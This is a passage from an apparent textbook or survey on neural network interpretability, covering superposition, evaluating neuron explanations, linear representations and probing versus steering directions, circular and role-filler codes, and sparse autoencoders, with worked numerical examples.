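Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call them polysemantic, and call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to only one thing. According to Elhage and colleagues, neurons in large language models seem to rarely correspond to one clean feature, by which they mean a property of the input.

One possible cause of polysemanticity is that the network represents features along separate directions that don't line up with the neurons. In the mixed version of the egg-and-cube layer, both neurons respond to colour and shape, but the directions for colour and shape are at right angles. Rotating the axes back gives each feature its own coordinate again. Shi and colleagues stress that such a layer is not in superposition, however polysemantic its neurons look.

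In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so no choice of axes can give each feature a coordinate of its own. Take three quantities, a, b and c, that are never negative and usually zero, and store them in two neurons. Shi and colleagues analyse an arrangement in which the three directions are 120° apart:

- a points along (1, 0)
- b points along (−0.5, 0.87)
- c points along (−0.5, −0.87)

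The activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its quantity. The first neuron's activation is therefore a − 0.5b − 0.5c and the second's is 0.87b − 0.87c, so both neurons are polysemantic.

To read a back, we multiply each neuron by the matching entry of a's direction and add the results, which gives a − 0.5b − 0.5c. Reading b or c works the same way, so every reading is the true value minus half of each of the other two. These unwanted terms are the interference. A ReLU after the reading removes it if only one quantity is present:

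| True values (a, b, c) | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one quantity is present, all three readings are exact. When two are present, each of those two is read as half its true size. When all three are present, the activation vector is (0, 0), the same as when none is present, so no method of reading could tell these two cases apart.

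How much this matters depends on how often the quantities occur together. Suppose each one is either 0 or 1 and is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are then present on about 0.03% of inputs. Giving a and b a neuron each and dropping c would instead cause an error on 1% of inputs. The average squared error, summed over the three quantities, is about 0.00015 with sharing and 0.01 without it. If each quantity were present half the time, sharing would be slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.5.

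Elhage and colleagues observed this effect of sparsity in small trained networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger layers can store far more features, because the number of directions nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

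Superposition makes a single neuron a poor variable to intervene on, because changing one neuron can change the readings of several quantities at once. Suppose a, b and c are all absent and an experimenter sets the first neuron to −1. Their readings become −1, 0.5 and 0.5, so later layers would receive b and c at half strength.

### How to test an explanation of a neuron

A neuron with several meanings is easy to describe wrongly, and researchers often use software to write short explanations for thousands of neurons. They therefore need a score to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 such scores.

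They start with a simple example. Six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron is active only for the three pets. Some possible explanations are:

| Explanation | Active pictures that fit | Fitting pictures that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

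"Animal" is as good a label as "pet" if we check only the pictures that activate the neuron, and "dog" is as good as "pet" if we check only the pictures that fit the label. "Pet" has a higher IoU than all the other labels.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the scores. Starting from a correct explanation, they either deleted half of the labels for its concept at random, which made the explanation too narrow, or added random labels until there were twice as many, which made it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. To pass, a score had to do so for more than 90% of neurons, and only five of the 18 clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, and two other standard scores for rare categories, F1 and AUPRC. Checking only the inputs that activate a neuron most, which is probably the most common method, never detected the extra labels. Szegedy and colleagues'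 comparison of top images has the same limitation.

How the inputs are sampled also matters. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used a language model to explain neurons in another language model, and scored the explanations by correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random text. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested correlation on a similar mixture, it detected the extra labels for only about 60% of neurons, but for almost all of them on evenly sampled inputs. Most neurons are rarely active, so a sample that is half top-activating text contains too few of the cases where an overly broad explanation fails.

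Explanations of polysemantic neurons are usually too narrow. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, "cat" describes only part of what it does, and a score computed only on pictures of cats won't show this. Like a successful probe, even a perfect explanation of what a neuron responds to doesn't show whether the network uses the neuron.

### Training networks to have usable neurons

Another approach is to train a network so that its neurons are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and gradually reduced the share they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely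 to spread one quantity over many neurons.

This also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would fill in most of the zeros.

One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For this, the model relies mainly on two neurons in the first feed-forward layer. One is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The two neurons look like proper variables, one for whether a quotation mark opens at a given position and the other for which kind it is.

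The researchers also used their account of another task to predict failures. One coordinate of the residual stream tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging over all the text so far. In a long list the average becomes diluted, so they predicted that the model would close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and so did dense models (ordinary models without forced zeros) of similar ability.

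Across 20 simple tasks, the parts of a sparse model needed for a task had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those needed in a dense model with the same loss. But some of the parts that Gao and colleagues interpreted had other meanings elsewhere in the training data, and on harder tasks the sparse models still spread concepts over several neurons that also had other functions.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. When the total number of weights was fixed, setting more of them to zero made the model easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes scale and computation as obstacles.

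Even in these models, most of the remaining weights have no simple description. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and had a language model describe the places in a text where this changed the predictions. They then restored each weight only where its description applied, to test whether this repaired most of the damage. On new text, it did so reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in another sparse model. In two dense models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%.

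Another option is to limit how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories. Each feed-forward layer had 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active at any position kept their values. They had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to guess which of 20 new pieces of text activated it. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% by chance. Half of the 20 pieces activated the neuron, so this test probably tolerates descriptions that are too broad, but they used the same test for both models. The drawback was that the sparse model had eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense one.

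Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, as the superposition hypothesis would predict. The experiment used a model of real text whose original neurons were known.

To study existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In a preliminary experiment, they changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. The translation to the dense model is linear, so changing one sparse-model coordinate moves the dense model's activations along a fixed direction, which will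 generally involve many of its neurons.

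## Directions and subspaces

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, so it can pick out a quantity that a network spreads over many of them. A linear probe uses the weights to read a concept from an activation vector. Researchers can also add the same weights to the vector to change it, which they call steering. Several directions together span a subspace, such as a plane.

### The linear representation hypothesis

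The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. It goes back to a 2013 finding that, in word embeddings, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023.

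These papers mean different things by it. One claim is that a weighted sum of the activations gives a concept's value. Another is that adding a fixed vector changes the concept without changing unrelated ones. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) calls these the measurement and intervention senses of "linear". A third claim is that an activation vector is the sum of one vector for each concept present. All three claims hold for the egg-and-cube layer, because its activation vector is colour × (1, 0) + shape × (0, 1).

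Lee and colleagues also separate a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all the features a network uses, from a weak version, which covers only some. The strong version has counterexamples, but the weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. They therefore want every claim to name the model, layer, concept and dataset, and to say whether it is about reading the concept or about the network's use of it.

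Whether a network represents a concept linearly can depend on how the concept is defined. One study used a small GPT trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. Let m be +1 for a piece belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's piece, and let p be +1 if that player has black and −1 if they have white. A piece is black when m × p is +1, and no weighted sum of m and p classifies all four combinations correctly.

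### Three ways to find a direction

Suppose a layer has two neurons and its activation vector is h = (c + z, z), where c is the concept of interest and z is an unrelated variable. Each variable is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability.

The most common method is to train a linear probe and use its weights as the direction. Here the weights (1, −1) recover c exactly, because (c + z) − z = c. This method assumes that whatever best predicts the label is the concept itself. As Park and colleagues note, if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe trained to detect language could also pick up gender.

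Another method takes the average activation vector for inputs with the concept and subtracts the average for inputs without it. The averages here are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0). The method assumes the two groups are otherwise alike on average. If z matched c on three-quarters of inputs, the difference would be (3, 1), and adding it would also raise z.

A more careful method compares paired inputs that differ only in the concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". If z is the same within each pair, the difference is (2, 0) however strongly c and z are correlated in ordinary text. But good pairs can be hard to find. The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that "king" and "queen" differ in gender but are also different playing cards. According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation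 Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), a concept such as truthfulness does not correspond to any particular pair of words.

### Reading and changing

The probe and the difference of means gave different directions for the same layer. Both are correct, because the probe's weights are for reading c from the activations, while the difference of means is how the activations change when c changes. When c rises from −1 to +1, the activation vector moves by (2, 0). Adding the probe's weights, (1, −1), to the activation vector also raises the probe's reading of c by 2, but it lowers the second neuron by 1. That neuron carries z, so any later layer that uses z receives the wrong value.

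The second neuron contains no information about c, but it has a large weight in the probe because it cancels the z in the first neuron. The same problem arises in brain imaging. A surgeon deciding what tissue to remove needs to know where a signal comes from, and a classifier's weights may not show this. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) shows how to convert one kind of direction into the other by multiplying the weights by the data's covariance matrix, which lists how much each pair of coordinates varies together. In the example, this turns (1, −1) into (1, 0).

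Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the difference matters in language models. They constructed a family of directions that runs from a good probe to the difference of means:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within each class, I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ reduces the effect of that covariance. In the two-neuron example, the formula gives (1 + λ, −1) up to scale. This is close to the probe (1, −1) when λ is near zero and close to (1, 0) when λ is very large.

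They tested these directions for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so they scaled each push to change the models' predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. The best probe was never the best direction for steering. Steering worked better closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, however, a direction partway along the family had an effect 27 to 56% stronger than the difference of means. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

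The best layer for probing can also differ from the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a multimodal model, probes were most accurate at layer 27 but steering was most effective at layer 20. The common practice of choosing where to intervene by probe accuracy would have missed the better layer.

Some concepts may have no useful direction for steering. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model answer correctly more often, including probe weights and the difference of means. In small evaluations, all seven changed the outputs, but none consistently raised the success rate on new questions. Similarly, Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown". The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong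 answers had been unstable, but steering rarely corrected a wrong answer. This is not very surprising, since a direction can indicate that an answer is probably wrong without containing the right one.

### Angles between directions

The angle between two directions depends on the choice of coordinates, though researchers often use it to compare directions and treat two concepts at right angles as unrelated. In the original egg-and-cube layer, the directions for colour, (1, 0), and shape, (0, 1), are at right angles. If we replace the first neuron with the sum of the two neurons and adjust the last layer to compensate, the activation vector becomes (c + z, z), where c is colour and z is shape. Changing the shape now moves the vector along (1, 1), at 45° to the colour direction.

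This re-mixing also made the direction that reads a variable differ from the direction that changes it. In the original coordinates, (1, 0) both reads and changes colour. When a matrix R re-mixes the coordinates, displacements are multiplied by R, but reading weights must be multiplied by the transpose of R⁻¹ to give the same readings. Sadeghi and Becker used this distinction to transfer directions between models, with linear maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance. In 11 of 12 pairs of models, the transferred difference of means kept less of its steering effect than that.

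*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. For example, the claim that a weighted sum can read colour remains true after any invertible re-mixing, while the claim that colour and shape are at right angles remains true after a rotation but not after the re-mixing above.

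Measuring the angle between two vectors requires an inner product, a rule that takes the vectors and gives a number. The most familiar one, the dot product, multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Others have the form aᵀMb, where the matrix M weights pairs of coordinates differently. Park and colleagues show that training does not determine which one to use. At the end of a language model, the probability of word y after context x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation vector and γ(y) is a vector for the word. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, which stay the same if we multiply every λ(x) by an invertible matrix and every γ(y) by the inverse of its transpose. Any linear layer allows the same kind of change.

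Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product so that concepts which can vary independently are at right angles. They identify these concepts using counterfactual pairs of words. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not, because a word can't be changed in both ways at once. Fitting the inner product's matrix M directly would require directions for a huge number of concepts, so they assume that any two concepts which can vary independently are also statistically independent for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. After an arbitrary choice of scale for each concept in a full set of such concepts, this gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

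In the two-neuron layer, the covariance matrix of the activations has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). If M is this inverse, the inner product of the colour direction (1, 0) and the shape direction (1, 1) is zero, so they are at right angles again. Multiplying (1, 0) by M also gives (1, −1), so M converts the direction that changes colour into the weights that read it.

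Park and colleagues tested their proposal on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of 27 concepts, the differences between paired words aligned with a common direction much more closely than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. They then used M to turn the male-to-female direction for words into a steering vector for contexts. After "Long live the", adding enough of this vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. As predicted, steering in this direction did not affect the choice between "king" and "King".

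The right angles are weak evidence. A follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the method to concepts without natural opposites, such as "animal", and to hierarchies of them. A post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, repeated that paper's analysis with made-up categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found the same pattern of right angles. The pattern also appeared when random numbers replaced the trained word vectors. Words for joy were centred near zero on the axis for sadness, although opposites should presumably point in opposite directions. The post attributes the right angles to the new inner product, which spreads the word vectors out as evenly as it can, and to the fact that random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles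 anyway. This objection doesn't apply to the steering results.

Another limit, which Lee and colleagues stress, is that the argument covers only the last layer, while most studies find that linear probes and steering work best in the middle layers. In those layers researchers mostly use the ordinary inner product, although training does not guarantee that it is meaningful. It still often works reasonably well. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* attributes this to gradient descent, which tends to put independent concepts almost at right angles in the paper's theoretical model.

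### Codes on a circle

Some concepts need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. If the days are evenly spaced on a unit circle with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate alone cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. The vector that moves one day forward also depends on the starting day. Going from Monday to Tuesday adds (−0.38, 0.78), but going from Thursday to Friday adds (0, −0.87).

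Any two directions span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition that distinguishes a two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional ones. They call a feature irreducible if no shift and rotation of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Colour and shape in the egg-and-cube layer form a reducible feature because they are independent. The circles scored well on approximate versions of both conditions. As Engels and colleagues acknowledge, the definition is purely statistical, so meeting it doesn't show that a network uses the circle.

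To test whether models use these circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B did about as well or better. GPT-2 answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, even though it has the circles too. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted a plane in which the days or months formed a circle, moved the activation to another day's position, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector.

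Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the angle varied continuously with time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Times of day did shift the angle, but by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

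Few activations seem to lie between the days on the circle. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early layer's activation around the circle at a steady speed, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. Prompts that were ambiguous between two days moved the activation towards the centre instead of around the edge. In tens of thousands of web excerpts, the activations formed seven clusters after the researchers removed the shift that each context gave to all seven days. These results favour a variable with seven values over a continuous angle, at least for weekdays, which are already discrete.

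Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, when asked for the month six months after August, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. A circular representation of the months suggests a different algorithm, in which the model rotates half a turn from August. The circle is present at the word "August", but layer 18 combines the two numbers at the end of the prompt, where the circle appears only several layers later.

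Their main evidence comes from interchange interventions on subspaces that they trained to carry the sum. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months made the model answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. In the other direction, copying the sum from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Transfers in this direction gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never gave a month. They worked even for questions the model got wrong. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model had computed 30 but failed to convert it to the right month.

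The sum is stored on circles too, but their periods suit decimal arithmetic: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 4 and 14, for example, share a position on the circle of period 10 and are opposite each other on the circle of period 20. Feucht and colleagues fitted these circles on plain addition and used them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, though they had to make the change ten times larger. They also found 28 neurons in layer 18 that write to the circles. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other feed-forward neurons to zero left it at 86%. This result strengthens the steering evidence, because an intervention on a learned subspace can succeed through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

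The results of Engels and colleagues are compatible with this. Changing the position on the circle at "August" changes the month the model starts from, and the answer changes accordingly, whatever method the model uses to add. The experiment shows that the circle represents the month, but not that the model adds by moving around it.

### Products of roles and fillers

Addition has a problem with order. If the vector for a sentence were the sum of one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that networks solve this by multiplying. Each word is a filler with its own vector f, and each position, such as subject or object, is a role with its own vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry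 of r. The proposed representation adds up these tables and applies a linear map:

W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

Let "cats" be (1, 0) and "dogs" be (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object be (0, 1). If we ignore the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while "dogs chase cats" gives one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying either table by the subject vector gives the vector for the animal that is chasing.

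McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the representations of seven language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27b. Their most extensive tests used GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic, logic, code and language. When they replaced the model's own representation with the formula's output, its behaviour stayed largely the same. They also intervened on the roles. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

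McCoy and colleagues have evidence against an alternative to the product, in which every combination of word and role, such as "cats as subject", has its own unrelated direction. They fitted the formula on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the formula still worked on sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. Unrelated directions would give no basis for that prediction. With 10,000 words and 10 roles, they would also require 100,000 directions, while the product needs 10,010 vectors.

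### Nonlinear or only multidimensional

The circles refute the claim that each concept has a single direction whose strength gives its value, but none of these language-model results refutes every claim in the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues say that their circles are linear in one sense, since each lies in a plane, but not one-dimensional. Weighted sums can still identify the day, because if we use each day's position as a set of weights, the correct day's weights give the largest sum. Adding a fixed vector can also turn Monday's representation into Tuesday's.

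Products of roles and fillers cause a different difficulty, because the vector a word contributes depends on its role. Within one role, everything is still linear. Changing the subject from "cats" to "dogs" always adds the same vector, and a weighted sum can read the subject as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others. But the same change in the object adds a different vector, so averaging over both positions would give a direction for "dogs" that is wrong for both.

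The clearest counterexample to linear reading comes from the GRU, an older type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GRUs represented a token's position by concentric layers, like those of an onion. The position then depends on the distance from the centre, which no weighted sum gives, however many directions the subspace includes.

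## Features learned by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. It learns this dictionary from the activations without labels, whereas probes and differences of means find a direction only for a concept that somebody has already thought of and labelled. Researchers hope that the dictionary vectors will match the directions along which a layer in superposition stores its many features. Each dictionary element, called a latent, is then a candidate variable.

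### How an SAE works

To train an SAE, researchers run the model on a large body of text and collect the activation vectors from one place, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. An encoder turns each activation vector x into a list of latent activations:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ holds the reading weights of latent i, cᵢ is a constant for that latent, and b is a vector of constants that all the latents share. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation vector:

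x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the latent's entry in the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents and is weighted by λ. The dictionary vectors have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise make the penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening the vectors and shrinking the activations.

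An SAE can undo superposition in the layer that stores a, b and c in two neurons by giving each quantity its own latent. The SAE can use the three directions 120° apart as both the reading weights and the dictionary vectors for its three latents. When only a is present, only its latent is nonzero after the ReLU, and the decoder returns 1 × (1, 0).

The penalty also pushes useful activations below their correct values, a problem that newer designs avoid. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero. In every design, the researcher chooses the dictionary size, which is often 16 to 64 times the number of neurons. After training, a person or a language model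 reads the texts that activate each latent and labels it.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues demonstrated the method on a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Its feed-forward part had 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. They argued that the typical latent was interpretable, and that several were specific causal units with no matching neuron. They took no position on whether models really consist of such features or the features are just a convenient description. Within a year, researchers had trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

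### What the training objective leaves out

The objective rewards a dictionary for reconstructing activation vectors from few latents, and neither of its terms measures the causal effect of those vectors on the rest of the network. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a latent's effects on the output can then serve as an independent check.

Training therefore covers at most the first of the six tests for a variable. A low reconstruction error means that the latents together keep most of the layer's information. Researchers have to test afterwards whether the network uses a particular latent, and in what role.

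A common check replaces the activation vector with its reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text, compared with setting the vector to zero. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues report in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that a GPT-2 SAE with 768 latents avoided 91.5% of the damage done by zeroing, and one with 98,304 latents avoided 98.0%. Shi and colleagues would call this functional substitution. It tests the whole dictionary at once, and any dictionary that reconstructs the vectors accurately enough will pass, whatever its individual latents are, so testing one latent requires changing that latent alone.

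### Sparsity prefers objects to properties

The egg-and-cube layer has at least two dictionaries that reconstruct every activation vector exactly. One has a vector for each property and the other has a vector for each type of object:

| Dictionary | Vectors | Code for a red cube, (1, 1) | Active latents | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | red (1, 0), blue (−1, 0), cube (0, 1), egg (0, −1) | 1 × red + 1 × cube | 2 | 2 |
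| Objects | red cube (0.71, 0.71), red egg (0.71, −0.71), blue cube (−0.71, 0.71), blue egg (−0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 × red cube | 1 | 1.41 |

The figures are the same for the other three objects. Both dictionaries have four vectors of length 1 and a reconstruction error of zero, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is 1.41 for the object dictionary and 2 for the property dictionary. The object dictionary also needs only one active latent per object, while the property dictionary needs two. A TopK SAE with k = 1 could not use the property dictionary, because it would have to drop either the colour or the shape.

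This calculation does not involve the last layer. If we replaced that layer with one that uses only h₁ and outputs "red" or "blue", the network's output would no longer depend on shape. The SAE would still learn four types of object, because the activation vectors would be the same.

A larger dictionary can lead an SAE to learn combinations of properties instead of the individual properties. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one has room for nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The gap grows quickly with more properties. Ten properties with two values each need 20 latents, but their combinations need 1,024.

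Interpretability researchers have argued about SAE features using an imaginary network that draws animals. Its first thirty layers reduce the user's request to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty turn those numbers into a picture. If someone trained an SAE on the later layers, its latents would probably stand for giraffes and elephants, and a larger dictionary might include fat giraffes. But the drawing layers have no variable for giraffes. If an experimenter set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns. A dictionary of familiar animals gives no reason to expect this result, so it would fail the test of predicting new interventions.

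One reply is that a language model can do a huge number of different things but does only a few of them on any one text. An SAE that used a thousand latents for individual animals would have fewer left for Latin grammar and computer code, so using fifty latents for the properties of animals instead might lower its total loss. A limited number of latents does favor properties in this way, but the effect weakens as dictionaries grow.

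Another reply is that SAEs are useful even if they only sort inputs into cases. Software testers divide inputs into classes that a program should treat alike, then test each class instead of every input. Similarly, if the network treats all red cubes alike and treats red eggs differently, knowing the four types saves a lot of work. Some knowledge, such as the birthdays of celebrities, may also have no structure beyond a list of cases. This is a good defence of using SAEs, but it doesn't show that the latents are the variables the network computes with. Accepting this defence also means accepting that an account built from cases will probably go wrong on unfamiliar inputs where the network does not.

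### Larger dictionaries

If SAEs found a network's true variables, a larger dictionary should add missing ones and leave the others unchanged. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 and two trained on Gemma 2 2B. They looked for canonical units, their term for a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the sum now counts it twice, so the researchers swap the latent in for its counterparts in the smaller SAE. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right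 angles. In GPT-2, they treated a latent as new if its similarity to every vector in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. One new latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstructions were noticeably worse wherever that latent was active. Many of the other 879 latents were finer versions of ones the smaller SAE already had, and some resembled several of those at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

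To see whether large SAEs learn such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of the first. This meta-SAE rebuilt 49,152 vectors from 2,304 latents, using about four for each. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

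This is good evidence that many latents in a large SAE are not basic units, but it doesn't show that the parts are basic. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors, and it is also trained to favour sparse solutions. Given nine latents for the nine coloured shapes, it would copy them. It would learn colours and shapes separately only if its dictionary were too small to hold all nine copies. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives the right units, and advise choosing a size to suit the task. SAEs of the same size that start from different random weights can also learn different latents.

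*Tree SAE* (2026), which introduces a hierarchical design, measures composition by averaging each latent's highest cosine similarity to any other latent. If the directions for three colours and three shapes are all at right angles, the six property latents score 0, while the nine combination latents score 0.5 because "blue square" shares a part with "blue circle". In the egg-and-cube layer, however, both dictionaries score 0, so a low score doesn't rule out composition.

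### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent in a smaller one. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". To detect a split, they train a probe on the best latent for a concept, then add a second latent. If the probe's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, rises by more than 0.03, they count the two latents as a split. Such splits do little harm, since both latents are easy to recognise.

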